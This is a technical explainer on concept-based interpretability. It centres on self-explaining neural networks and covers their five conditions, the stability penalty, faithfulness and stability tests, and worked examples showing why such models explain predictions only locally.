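# Unsupervised concept learning for interpretability, and what local and global explanations can show

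## What are concepts, and what makes an explanation local or global?

Interpretability research studies how people can understand why a machine learning model gives the answers it gives. Neural networks are hard to understand because they pass an input through many layers of multiplication by learned weights. A single prediction can take millions of multiplications, as Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning notes in its chapter *Methods Overview*, and nobody can follow that many steps. Many researchers therefore explain a finished network from the outside. Others build networks whose structure already contains an explanation, such as the self-explaining neural network (SENN) in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018). A SENN turns an input into a few higher-level quantities, called concepts, and weights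 each of them to reach its answer. It learns these concepts without anyone labelling them. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe it as interpretable locally but not globally, a distinction that is easier to see by starting with a model that is interpretable in both ways.

### The linear model as the standard

Suppose a lender scores loan applications with this formula:

score = 0.5 × income − 0.8 × debt + 2 × years in current job − 10

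Income and debt are in thousands of dollars, and the lender approves any application that scores zero or more. One applicant earns 40, owes 25 and has held the same job for 3 years. Income contributes +20, debt −20 and the job +6. With the constant of −10, the total is −4, so the lender refuses. Those four numbers explain the refusal completely. They also show how the applicant could be approved, since paying off $5,000 of debt would add the missing 4 points.

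The same weights explain the model as a whole. Each additional thousand of debt lowers every applicant's score by 0.8 points, regardless of income, and nothing outside the formula can change a score. Anyone who knows the weights and the constant can work out the model's answer to any new application.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola start from the linear model because its features are measured quantities, each weight gives the size and direction of a feature's contribution, and the contributions add up. This additivity lets a reader judge the effect of debt separately from the effect of income.

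A reader can still misinterpret a linear model. *Scope of Interpretability*, from an earlier edition of Molnar's textbook, describes a house-price model that uses both floor area and number of rooms. The weight on rooms may be negative, because among homes of equal size buyers may prefer fewer, larger rooms. That weight makes sense only alongside the weight on floor area. Molnar also doubts that anyone can picture even a five-feature linear model whole, and observes that people usually inspect such a model one weight at a time. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) argues on similar grounds that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep networks, because with very many features nobody can run the model in their head, and with heavily engineered features the individual weights lose their plain meaning. In *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, Zhang, Tiňo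 and colleagues (2020) do count a linear model with a great many features as interpretable, much as the source code of Linux is interpretable even if it overwhelms a developer. But they too require that the inputs mean something to people, and images don't meet this condition.

### From pixels to concepts

Now suppose the lender stops asking for figures and feeds a neural network a scan of each applicant's bank statement. The input is a large grid of brightness values. Someone could still list how much each pixel contributed to a refusal, but the list would be useless, because a given pixel is part of a digit on one statement and blank paper on the next. A pixel doesn't count against an applicant the way debt does. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola add that pixel-based explanations are often noisy and can be disrupted just by adding a constant to every pixel value.

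The usual way to show pixel contributions is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels with the most influence on the answer. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested what people learn from such maps. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a one-word caption written on each picture, so that a network could rely on the image, the caption or both. To find out which a network used, they removed the captions and measured how far accuracy fell. Fifty online workers then looked at saliency maps and rated how much the image and the caption had mattered. The workers correctly identified which mattered more 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The test was small, with three classes and two kinds of map. The workers did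 not rate any concept-based explanation, so the result is stronger evidence against saliency maps than for concepts.

A concept is a unit of explanation above raw inputs such as pixels, for example "striped" or "diagonal stroke". The model gives each concept a numerical value for each input. For the lender's scans, natural concepts would be the old features of income, debt and years in the job. The concept encoder, written h(x), turns an input x into concept values, and the task predictor turns those values into the final answer.

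Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, define a concept as any function from inputs to numbers between 0 (absent) and 1 (present), with values in between expressing degree. This definition is convenient for proofs, but it doesn't require that people understand the concept. For example, it includes a function that returns 1 whenever a scan has an odd number of dark pixels. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) notes that concepts are not easy to define precisely and lists desirable properties instead. Examples of a concept should be meaningful on their own, and different people should give them similar meanings. They should look alike and differ from examples of other concepts. The concept should also matter for the prediction. Whether people can grasp a concept's meaning is the question of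 its grounding, which a formula can't settle.

### Where the explanation and the concepts come from

A model with a built-in explanation computes its answer from the quantities in the explanation. The lender's formula, for example, adds up the contributions +20, −20 and +6. An after-the-fact, or post-hoc, explanation comes from a separate procedure applied to a finished model. LIME, for instance, fits a simple model to a network's behaviour around one input and uses that simple model as the explanation.

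*Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Du, Liu and Hu, 2018) describes a trade-off between built-in explanations, which are accurate but may reduce predictive performance, and after-the-fact explanations, which leave performance unchanged but only approximate what the model does. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) notes that an after-the-fact method cannot guarantee that the network uses the concepts at all, because nobody trained it on them. Built-in explanations can also be poor. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) warns that without further constraints, the intermediate values of these networks may encode spurious correlations and give unstable interpretations.

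A separate choice concerns the concepts themselves. People can label them, by marking for each training example which concepts are present, or an algorithm can discover them without such labels. Kůr and colleagues treat the two choices as independent, and all four combinations exist:

- A concept bottleneck model has a built-in explanation and, in its original form, labelled concepts. It predicts the concepts first and then the answer from them alone.
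- A SENN also has a built-in explanation, but it discovers its concepts.
- TCAV, the method of Kim and colleagues, works after the fact with concepts that people supply. An analyst collects pictures of, say, striped things and some random pictures, finds the direction in the network's internal activations that separates them, and checks whether a small step in that direction raises the score for "zebra".
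- ICE works after the fact and discovers its concepts, by splitting a trained classifier's activations into recurring patterns. People then look at the image regions where each pattern appears and try to name it.

Unsupervised discovery saves people from labelling concepts, but they still have to work out what each one means. Nobody controls what these methods learn, which is a reason to check the concepts they find. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) calls unsupervised approaches low-trust "by definition" for this reason, but that goes too far, because the concepts may or may not turn out to be sound when checked.

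### Local and global explanations

A local explanation explains one prediction and is valid for that input and, at most, for inputs close to it. A global explanation holds for all inputs. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines the difference precisely. A simple model is a local explanation at an input x\* if it closely matches the network on all inputs x with d(x, x\*) ≤ r, where d is a measure of distance and r is a radius. It is a global explanation if it closely matches the network across the whole region of intended use. The model must be simple in both cases, because otherwise the network would count as an explanation of itself.

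Local explanations are easier to get because a small region is often simpler than the whole. The value of a flat may depend on its size in a complicated way across a city. But *Scope of Interpretability* suggests that for a flat of 100 square metres, the effect of adding or removing 10 square metres may well be linear. The slope is then a good explanation for this flat, though it may not work well for a studio. In a linear model the slope is the same everywhere, so the local and global explanations use the same weights.

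Local explanations can take forms other than weights. In an example from *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026), "income" explains a loan decision because the model would probably decide the same way for any applicant with that income, regardless of age. The boundary between local and global explanations is not sharp. Zhang and colleagues allow for "semi-local" explanations of a group of similar inputs, and *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) places models anywhere along a spectrum. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) compares how much computation local and global explanations require.

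Many authors also use "global" in a weaker sense, for explanations that hold on average rather than for every input. *Methods Overview* describes global methods as ones that capture a model's average behaviour across a dataset. Kim and colleagues call TCAV global because its score covers a whole class. For zebras and the concept "striped", the score is the share of zebra pictures for which a step towards "striped" raises the zebra score. If it is 0.9, the step does not raise the zebra score for one zebra picture in ten. An explanation that is accurate on average can therefore be wrong about a particular input.

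### Three things that "global" can cover

Even in the strict sense, the word is ambiguous, because a network that works through concepts has several parts that someone might want explained. Suppose, for example, that the lender's scanning network has an encoder that produces values for income, debt and years in the job, and a task predictor that combines them into a score.

A global explanation may cover only the rule from concepts to answer. If the task predictor is the old formula, with weights of 0.5, −0.8 and 2 for everyone, the rule is global. If the network computes new weights for each statement, so that debt counts −0.8 for one applicant and −0.1 for the next, each set of weights explains its own decision and perhaps those of very similar applicants. Ji and colleagues make this distinction between coefficients that all inputs share and coefficients specific to each input, and note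 that the shared kind typically reduces to an ordinary linear model. The distinction also applies to medical-style scoring systems, where points for a few features add up to a risk. *Interpretability and Explainability* (Marcinkevičs and Vogt, 2020) classifies a system with one set of points for everybody as globally interpretable, and a "personalised" version, whose points differ between individuals, as only locally interpretable.

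A fixed rule explains little if the meaning of its concepts changes between inputs. For example, the encoder's "debt" value might follow loan repayments on most statements but rent on those from one bank that prints its columns in a different order. The weight would still be −0.8 for everyone, so an auditor who read it as a penalty for debt would be wrong about every customer of that bank. A global explanation may therefore also have to cover the meaning of each concept, which requires the concept to mean the same thing on all inputs. Conversely, "debt" could mean debt on every statement while its weight changes from one applicant to the next.

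The most demanding kind of global explanation covers the whole network, including how it computes its concepts. The lender may have a fixed rule and a "debt" value that is right on every statement without knowing whether the encoder gets that value by adding up repayments or by recognising debt collectors' letterheads. Du and colleagues similarly define global interpretability as understanding how a model works by inspecting its structure and parameters. *Scope of Interpretability* describes such a complete view as very hard to achieve in practice, even for models far smaller than a neural network.

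Authors often don't say which of these they mean. For example, Poeta and colleagues classify the explanations of SENN as local and those of the concept bottleneck model as global. This distinction makes sense for the rule that maps concepts to an answer, but it cannot apply to the whole network, because both models compute their concepts with a neural network that the explanation doesn't cover.

### Who needs which

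People want a global explanation mainly when they have to judge a model before using it. Du and colleagues describe this as the difference between trusting a model and trusting a prediction. In medicine, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends global explanations for checking that a model relies on clinically relevant features across patient populations. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) says they are useful for detecting a bias, or an artefact that the model learned instead of the real object. It also says that researchers usually settle for explaining individual cases because a global explanation has to relate all of the model's predictions to each other.

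Some checks need a global explanation, such as verifying that a lender's model never uses race. With the original formula, anyone can verify that race is not among the terms, although a feature that correlates with race could still stand in for it. Local explanations cannot establish that the scanning network never uses race. One decision in which race played a part would disprove it, but even ten thousand explained decisions in which race played no part would not guarantee the same for the next one. A fixed rule from concepts to answer is not enough either, even if no concept refers to race. The bank statement carries the applicant's name, which might influence the value the encoder gives to "debt". To rule that out, an auditor would have to know how the encoder works.

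Someone contesting a single decision usually needs only a local explanation. *Rule Generation for Classification* (2021) observes that rejected loan applicants might expect an explanation specific to them, so that they can change their status in future. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) also uses the question of why a particular application failed as its standard example of a local question. Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, as Zhang and colleagues summarise it, people can contest automated decisions that significantly affect them. The explanation must be accurate for the decision at issue, and *Methods Overview* cautions that methods such as LIME, which are themselves estimates, may not suit high-stakes justification. The applicant who scored −4 needs to know that debt lowered the score by 20 points and that owing 5 thousand less would have been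 enough. How the model treats other people matters only if the complaint is that it treats them better.

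## How does a self-explaining neural network learn and use its concepts?

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola built the SENN by relaxing a linear model, such as the lender's formula, in three steps. Each step makes the model more flexible but makes its weights harder to read as weights, so they added conditions to keep the weights readable.

### From fixed weights to a SENN

If x is the list of features and θ the list of weights, the usual shorthand for a linear model, leaving out the constant, is

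f(x) = θᵀx

The first step lets the weights depend on the input:

f(x) = θ(x)ᵀx

A neural network now computes a new set of weights θ(x), called relevances, for every input x. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola warn that without further constraints this model is nearly as powerful as any deep network and no more interpretable. For example, any function F(x), however opaque, can be written as the weighted sum θ(x)ᵀx for every input except zero by setting θ(x) = F(x)·x / ‖x‖², where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared features. These weights explain nothing about F. The weights become informative only if they barely change between similar inputs, so that near any input x₀ the model behaves like a linear model with the fixed weights θ(x₀).

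In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2018), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer objected that computing θ(x) with a neural network "just moves the uninterpretability". That is true of how the weights are produced, since nobody can read off why debt counted −0.8 for a particular applicant. But the applicant can still use the −0.8, as long as it also holds for slightly different applications.

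The second step replaces the raw features with k concepts:

f(x) = θ(x)ᵀh(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

The concept encoder h can be a neural network, but Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also allow sums over chosen groups of features, feature detectors designed by experts, and distances to stored examples, hᵢ(x) = ‖x − zᵢ‖. Setting h(x) = x makes the raw features the concepts.

The last step replaces the sum with a more general aggregator g:

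f(x) = g(θ₁(x)h₁(x), …, θₖ(x)hₖ(x))

This generality matters more for the theory than in practice, because they used a plain sum in all their experiments.

### The five conditions

Not every model of this form qualifies as self-explaining. Definition 3.3 of the paper sets five conditions, in which zᵢ stands for the contribution θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x):

- **P1:** g is monotone and completely additively separable. Each contribution affects the output separately, so g cannot, for example, multiply two of them together.
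- **P2:** ∂g/∂zᵢ ≥ 0 for every i. A larger contribution never lowers the output.
- **P3:** θ is locally difference-bounded by h. For every input x₀ there are numbers δ > 0 and L such that ‖x − x₀‖ < δ implies ‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖. Near x₀, the relevances can change at most L times as much as the concept values do.
- **P4:** each hᵢ(x) is an interpretable representation of x.
- **P5:** k is small.

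The explanation of a prediction is then the list of k pairs (hᵢ(x), θᵢ(x)). Linear models satisfy the definition, and so do nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give a new input the label of the most similar known example.

A designer can guarantee P1 and P2 by choosing a suitable g, such as a plain sum or a sum with positive weights. P5 is also a design choice. For P4, the definition assumes that the concepts are interpretable and gives no test for it. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola leave P4 and P5 to the application.

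P3 measures change in concept values rather than in pixels. If two nearby images have identical concept values, their relevances must be identical too. But P3 sets no upper limit on L, so a model could satisfy it even if its relevances change sharply. L and δ may also differ from one input to the next. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola considered using a single L for all inputs but thought it too restrictive for real data, which often occupy irregular regions of the input space. This is why they call the model interpretable locally but not globally.

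### One prediction worked through

Suppose a SENN with three concepts classifies an image of a handwritten digit. Suppose also that the concepts happen to be easy to name: a diagonal stroke, a bar at the top and a curved base. The encoder gives this image the values 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. Because there are ten possible digits, the relevance network computes ten relevances for each concept, one per digit. For the digits 7 and 2 the sums look like this:

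| Concept | Value | Relevance for 7 | Contribution to 7 | Relevance for 2 | Contribution to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal stroke | 0.9 | 3.0 | +2.70 | 1.0 | +0.90 |
| Bar at the top | 0.7 | 2.0 | +1.40 | 0.5 | +0.35 |
| Curved base | 0.4 | −1.5 | −0.60 | 2.0 | +0.80 |
| Total score | | | 3.50 | | 2.05 |

If the other eight digits score lower, the SENN answers 7. The diagonal stroke contributes most to that answer. The curved base, which is more typical of a 2, counts against it. If 7 and 2 were the only candidates, the standard conversion from scores to probabilities would give 7 an 81 percent probability.

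A concept's relevance alone doesn't show whether the concept counted for or against a prediction. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, a blog post from a student project that re-implemented the model, points out that concept values can be negative. For example, a relevance of +2 and a value of −0.3 give a contribution of −0.6.

### Keeping the relevances stable

P3 is the condition that training has to enforce. To see how, suppose first that the relevances are constants. The output then depends on the input only through the concept values, and the chain rule gives

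∇ₓf(x) = wᵀJₕ(x)

Here ∇ₓf(x) lists how fast the output changes with each input feature, and w lists how fast it changes with each concept value. Jₕ(x), the Jacobian of h, is the table of how fast each concept value changes with each input feature. In a model that adds up concepts with constant weights, w is simply the list of weights. The relevances θ(x) of a SENN should therefore play the part of w. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found this hard to enforce directly, so they put θ(x) in place of w and penalised any difference between the two sides:

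‖∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)ᵀJₕ(x)‖

A computer can calculate every term in this penalty. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited*, another blog post on extending the model, describes the penalty as comparing the slope of the actual SENN with the slope of a SENN whose relevances are held fixed.

The product rule shows what this requires of θ. When g is a plain sum,

∇ₓf(x) = θ(x)ᵀJₕ(x) + h(x)ᵀJ_θ(x)

where J_θ(x) is the table of how fast each relevance changes with each input feature. The first term cancels, and the penalty equals ‖h(x)ᵀJ_θ(x)‖. It measures how much the output changes because the relevances change, and it is zero when they stay constant around x.

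Even a slow change in a relevance can make it misleading when the concept value is large. In the lender's model, suppose the relevance of debt is −0.8 for an applicant who owes 25 thousand, but rises by 0.01 with each further thousand. Debt contributes 25 × −0.8 = −20 points. Judging by the relevance, another thousand of debt would lower the score by 0.8 points. The contribution would actually become 26 × −0.79 = −20.54, a drop of only 0.54. The slope at exactly 25 is −0.8 + 25 × 0.01 = −0.55, so the penalty, the gap between the slope and the relevance, is 0.25.

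The penalty does not guarantee P3, because changes in different relevances can cancel out. If two concepts both have the value 1, one relevance can rise while the other falls by the same amount, and the penalty stays at zero although the explanation has changed. The penalty also does not keep the concept values stable. In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* (2019), small changes to an image of a 9 gave it concept values close to those of an image of a 2.

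Training is also slow, because it has to compute how the slope of the network changes with its parameters, which means differentiating a second time. *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (2020), which introduces a rival model called FLINT, reports that a SENN took 2,311 seconds to train on handwritten digits, while FLINT took 518. On a set of sketches, the SENN took 10,548 seconds and FLINT took 1,207.

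### Learning the concepts

When experts can specify concepts, such as the irregular outline of a tumour, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola prefer to use those. Otherwise the SENN has to learn its own concepts, which they think should meet three requirements.

The first is fidelity, which means that the concept values should preserve the relevant information in the input. To achieve this, they train h as the encoder in an autoencoder. A second network, the decoder, tries to rebuild the input from the concept values alone, and training penalises the difference between the input x and the reconstruction x̂. If h discarded the shape of a digit, the decoder could not rebuild the image well. But *Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited* objects that this training can also lead h to keep details that help to redraw the image but are irrelevant to the task. For a digit classifier, the slant of the handwriting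 might be such a detail.

Diversity requires that a few non-overlapping concepts be enough to represent any input. To encourage this, training favours encoders that activate only a few concepts for each input. This sparsity limits how many concepts a reader has to consider at once, but *Self-Explaining Neural Networks* notes that it does not prevent overlap, since a single concept might still mix the thickness of a line with its roundness.

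Grounding means that people should immediately understand each concept. To achieve this, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola show prototypes for each concept i, which are the few training examples with the highest values of hᵢ(x). If these are all images with a strong diagonal stroke, a reader can conclude that the concept stands for diagonal strokes. They also suggest two alternatives for future work. One is to generate an artificial image that activates one concept and no others, by maximising hᵢ(x) minus the sum of the other concept values. The other is to inspect the encoder's learned image filters.

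Grounding is the only one of the three demands that training does not reward. The prototypes are chosen after the concepts are fixed, so training cannot correct a concept whose prototypes have nothing visible in common. The reviewer who objected to θ(x) raised a similar problem with the autoencoder. To favour meaningful features, its measure of reconstruction error would have to ignore noise and compare only the features that people find interpretable, and designing such a measure requires knowing those features in advance. Without such a measure, the reviewer saw "no guarantee" that the learned features are any more interpretable than the input.

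### The full training objective

The three parts of training come together in one quantity to minimise:

loss = L_y(f(x), y) + λL_θ(f) + ξL_h(x, x̂)

L_y measures how far the prediction f(x) is from the correct answer y, L_θ is the stability penalty, and L_h is the penalty on the concepts. The constant λ sets how strongly training favours stable relevances over accuracy. The relevances can change freely at λ = 0, and a high λ pushes the model towards a linear rule around each input. The constant ξ sets the weight of the concept penalty. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set it to 0.00002 whenever the network learned its own concepts. They attach ξ to the reconstruction error in their formula but call it the "sparsity strength parameter" in their appendix. The student re-implementation resolves this inconsistency by defining L_h as the sum of a reconstruction term and a sparsity term.

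All parts of the network train together, so the correct answers also influence which concepts emerge. The method is unsupervised only in that nobody labels the concepts. Every training image of a digit is still labeled with the correct digit.

Researchers have since applied the design in other fields. Marcinkevičs and Vogt report that Quinn and colleagues used it on 25 datasets about microbes living in and on the body. *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (2025) uses the same three-part loss to train a system that allocates capacity in mobile networks.

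### Accuracy in the 2018 experiments

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested SENNs on two image datasets and several tabular ones. The image datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). The tabular data came from the UCI repository, a public collection of standard datasets, and from COMPAS, a set of records about defendants that includes a company's software-generated scores for their risk of reoffending.

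The networks learned concepts only for the images. For COMPAS and the UCI data, they used h(x) = x, so the "concepts" were the raw features. Those experiments test whether input-dependent weights work but provide no evidence about learned concepts.

On MNIST, a SENN without the stability penalty classified 99.11 percent of test images correctly. At λ = 1, the strongest penalty tested, accuracy was 98.7 percent. The penalty therefore reduced accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points, though most reasonable networks do well on MNIST. On COMPAS, a SENN reached 82.02 percent accuracy, while logistic regression, which uses fixed weights, reached 78.54 percent. The difference suggests that letting weights vary between defendants helped. A comparison with an ordinary neural network would have shown whether the SENN's form reduced accuracy.

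On CIFAR-10 the SENN reached 78.56 percent accuracy, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola considered on par with regularised models of that size. *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* later reported 77.8 percent for a SENN on CIFAR-10 and 84.7 percent for an ordinary network. The gap was about six points on images of clothing, half a point on MNIST and essentially zero on the sketches.

Two of the three NeurIPS reviewers asked how much the design reduced accuracy, and one complained that the submission had no accuracy figures for tasks such as MNIST. The published paper gives these figures in an appendix.

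### Testing faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if the concepts with high relevance are the ones that matter to the prediction. To measure this, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola removed one feature or concept at a time, recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell, and calculated the correlation between these drops and the relevances. Removing a feature from an ordinary image classifier is awkward because something else, such as black pixels, must replace it. In a SENN, setting a concept's relevance to zero removes it.

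In the worked example, removing the diagonal stroke in this way lowers the probability of a 7 from 81 to 41 percent. Removing the bar at the top lowers it to 60 percent, and removing the curved base raises it to 95. The relevances of these strokes for 7 were 3.0, 2.0 and −1.5 respectively, and their correlation with the drops in probability is 0.99.

The experiments compared SENN with LIME and with SHAP, which uses game theory to divide a prediction among the features. This comparison used UCI datasets on subjects such as heart disease and diabetes, so it tested explanations based on raw features. A separate test on MNIST covered learned concepts. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola report that self-explaining models did better on their metrics.

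For a SENN, however, the test is partly circular. When the aggregator is a sum, setting a relevance to zero changes the score by exactly the contribution θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x), whatever the concept means. The test does not measure the effect of erasing the diagonal stroke from the image, because the relevance network would then compute new relevances for all the concepts. The test can also underrate an accurate explanation, because removing a concept with a high relevance and a value near zero barely changes the score, which lowers the correlation.

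*A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* describes a stricter test, which shuffles the concept values of each image but leaves the relevances unchanged. The diagonal stroke might receive the value of the curved base, for example. If the prediction depended on which concepts were present, accuracy should fall sharply. FLINT's accuracy fell by between 74 and 88 percentage points. The SENN's fell by 0.5 points on MNIST, 0.3 on the sketches, 10.9 on clothing and 17.5 on CIFAR-10. On MNIST and the sketches, it barely mattered which concept had which value, so the relevance network must have been doing most of the classification. A SENN can therefore pass the original test of faithfulness even when the concept values contribute little to its prediction.

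The original measure is still in use. Quantus, a software toolkit for evaluating explanations, includes it under the name Faithfulness Estimate. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) applied it to LIME, SHAP and a feature-removal method on 32 datasets.

### Testing stability

*On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018), a companion paper, gives two reasons why similar inputs should have similar explanations. First, an explanation meant to hold around a point has to stay roughly constant there. Second, people can use an explanation to predict what the model will do with a slightly different input only if it still applies to that input.

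They found that common methods often fail this requirement. In one example, a network identified a bull mastiff with a probability of 0.7308. After an almost invisible change to the photograph, the probability was 0.7307, but the saliency map looked completely different.

To measure instability at an input x, the SENN paper searches the nearby inputs x′ for the one that maximises

‖θ(x) − θ(x′)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

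This measure is the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the concepts. For methods that explain raw features, it uses their explanation in place of θ and the input in place of h. For categorical data such as COMPAS, where tiny changes make no sense, the search for the largest change covers only similar cases in the dataset.

SENN was substantially more stable than all the other methods on this measure. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's conference poster gives scores for a single image of a 7: 0.01 for SENN, 6.23 for LIME, and between 0.91 and 1.66 for saliency maps and four related methods. The search did not favour SENN, because it could follow SENN's slope directly to find the worst case but was limited to 40 trial inputs for LIME. LIME's true worst case may therefore be even worse.

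But the scores are hard to compare because they depend on the scale of the concepts. Multiplying all the concept values of a SENN by 10 and dividing all its relevances by 10 leaves every prediction and contribution unchanged, but makes the ratio a hundred times smaller. The companion paper acknowledges that no single value is ideal and uses the scores only to compare methods. Even that comparison is uncertain when one method uses concepts and the others use pixels. Comparing SENNs with and without the penalty gives stronger evidence. On MNIST, small changes to an image produced variable and sometimes contradictory explanations without the penalty, and steadier ones with the penalty at λ = 0.0002.

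In a more practical example from COMPAS, two defendants had identical records except that one was African American and the other was not. With the penalty, the SENN's explanations for the two defendants were consistent. This makes the decisions easier to compare but does not make them fair, because a model can be consistently biased.

On COMPAS and a breast cancer dataset, increasing λ made explanations more stable but lowered accuracy somewhat, although Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola often found that a modest penalty improved both. Accuracy fell considerably more in the student re-implementation.

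A more stable explanation is not always better, because an accurate explanation has to change if the model relies on background noise in some images and not in others. The companion paper suggests that someone debugging the model needs to see such noise, while someone trying to learn about the subject being modelled is better served by an explanation that leaves it out. Stability measures of this kind have also spread beyond SENN. For example, *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) examines the Local Lipschitz Estimate, among other measures.

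### Judging whether the explanations make sense

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola judged the remaining criterion, whether people can understand the explanations, by inspecting example images themselves, without a user study. They trained an MNIST model with only a handful of concepts and displayed each concept's prototypes. Concept 3 seemed to represent diagonal strokes, and it counted strongly in favour of the predicted digit in both of their examples. Concept 4, whose prototypes were mostly stylised 2s, counted against the predicted digit in one of them.

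The CIFAR-10 concepts were cruder, with prototypes that shared dominant colours and simple patterns such as stripes. The SENN once misclassified a deer as a ship, and its explanation suggested that the blue background had counted against "deer". Such an explanation might help someone diagnose an error, but this is one example that the researchers selected and interpreted themselves. *Concept Activation Regions* (2022) compared the five concepts of another MNIST SENN with strokes that people had named, and found good matches for three: a vertical line, a horizontal line and a loop.

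## Why is this network called interpretable locally but not globally?

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola write that their model is simple and interpretable "locally" but "not globally", because global simplicity "would entail sacrificing capacity". Capacity is the range of functions a model can represent. A linear model uses the same weights for every input, which severely limits its capacity. A SENN gains much more capacity by computing new weights θ(x) for each input, but those weights describe the model only near that input.

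*Functional Transparency for Structured Data* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2019), a later paper they wrote with others, gives a reason why a flexible model cannot be exactly simple even locally: "strict local linearity implies global linearity". Suppose a model were exactly linear in some neighbourhood of every input. Overlapping neighbourhoods must have the same weights, and a chain of overlapping neighbourhoods connects any two inputs, so all inputs would share one set of weights. A SENN that does more than a linear model must therefore let its relevances vary even between nearby inputs, and its local explanations can only be approximate.

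### A different linear model for every input

A model with two features makes this concrete. Let the features themselves be the concepts, so that h(x) = x, and let the relevances be

θ(x) = x / ‖x‖

where ‖x‖ is the distance from the origin, √(x₁² + x₂²). The prediction is then θ(x)ᵀx = ‖x‖² / ‖x‖ = ‖x‖, so the model computes that distance. The formula has no value at the origin itself, which the example leaves out. Four inputs at distance 5 give:

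| Input | Relevances | Contributions | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.8 + 3.2 | 5 |
| (−3, 4) | (−0.6, 0.8) | 1.8 + 3.2 | 5 |
| (3, −4) | (0.6, −0.8) | 1.8 + 3.2 | 5 |
| (−3, −4) | (−0.6, −0.8) | 1.8 + 3.2 | 5 |

Near (3, 4), the relevances work well as the weights of a linear model. For the input (3, 5), they give 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.8, and the true output is 5.83. For (−3, 4), the same weights give 1.4 instead of 5. The first feature's positive weight also has the wrong sign there, because raising that feature from −3 to −2 lowers the true output from 5 to 4.47.

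Training does not penalize this model. The stability penalty measures the difference between the slope of the output and the relevances. The slope of ‖x‖ is x / ‖x‖, which is θ(x), so the penalty is zero at every input, even though the first relevance changes sign between (3, 4) and (−3, 4).

Averaging the relevances over many inputs to get a global summary can make features that matter look irrelevant. Both features matter at (3, 4), where setting the first to zero lowers the prediction from 5 to 4, and setting the second to zero instead lowers it to 3. But the average relevance of each feature is zero over the four inputs in the table, and over any set of inputs spread evenly around the origin.

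Researchers who use SENNs have encountered this problem. *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* warns that a single mean "may average out opposing values", and sorts the explanations into groups before averaging. In *Interpretable Models for Granger Causality Using Self-explaining Neural Networks*, Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2021) studied which of several time series help to predict which others. They summarised each relevance by the median of its absolute value over time, so that positive and negative values could not cancel. In the table this gives 0.6 and 0.8, which correctly shows that both features matter but loses the direction of their effects. No single direction would be right, because, as Marcinkevičs and Vogt note, an effect may be neither positive nor negative, for instance when it depends on another variable.

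Averaging contributions instead of relevances would work here, since the contributions are 1.8 and 3.2 in every row, but it fails in other cases. If the lender measured debt as the difference from the average applicant's debt, the contributions of debt would average to zero even though its weight is −0.8 for every applicant.

The example also shows that a SENN can lack a global explanation in its own terms even when the function it has learned is simple. The four words "distance from the origin" explain this model completely for all inputs, but that description doesn't appear in the list of relevances for any input.

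### How little the stability condition excludes

Condition P3 requires that, near each input, the relevances change at most L times as much as the concept values. Both L and the size δ of the neighbourhood may differ between inputs. In the example, two inputs at the same distance r from the origin have relevances that differ by exactly 1/r times the distance between the inputs. At distance 5, L must be at least 0.2, and at distance 0.1 it must be at least 10. The required L grows without limit closer to the origin, so no single value works for all inputs. The model therefore meets the local condition that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola adopted but not the global one, which they rejected as too restrictive.

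When the concepts are the raw features, the local condition excludes very little. It holds for any θ that is locally Lipschitz, which means that near each input its rate of change stays below some limit. Ordinary networks built from standard layers easily satisfy this. Many also satisfy the global version, which requires a single L for all inputs, because that L can be enormous. The size of L is therefore what matters in practice, but the definition sets no limit on it.

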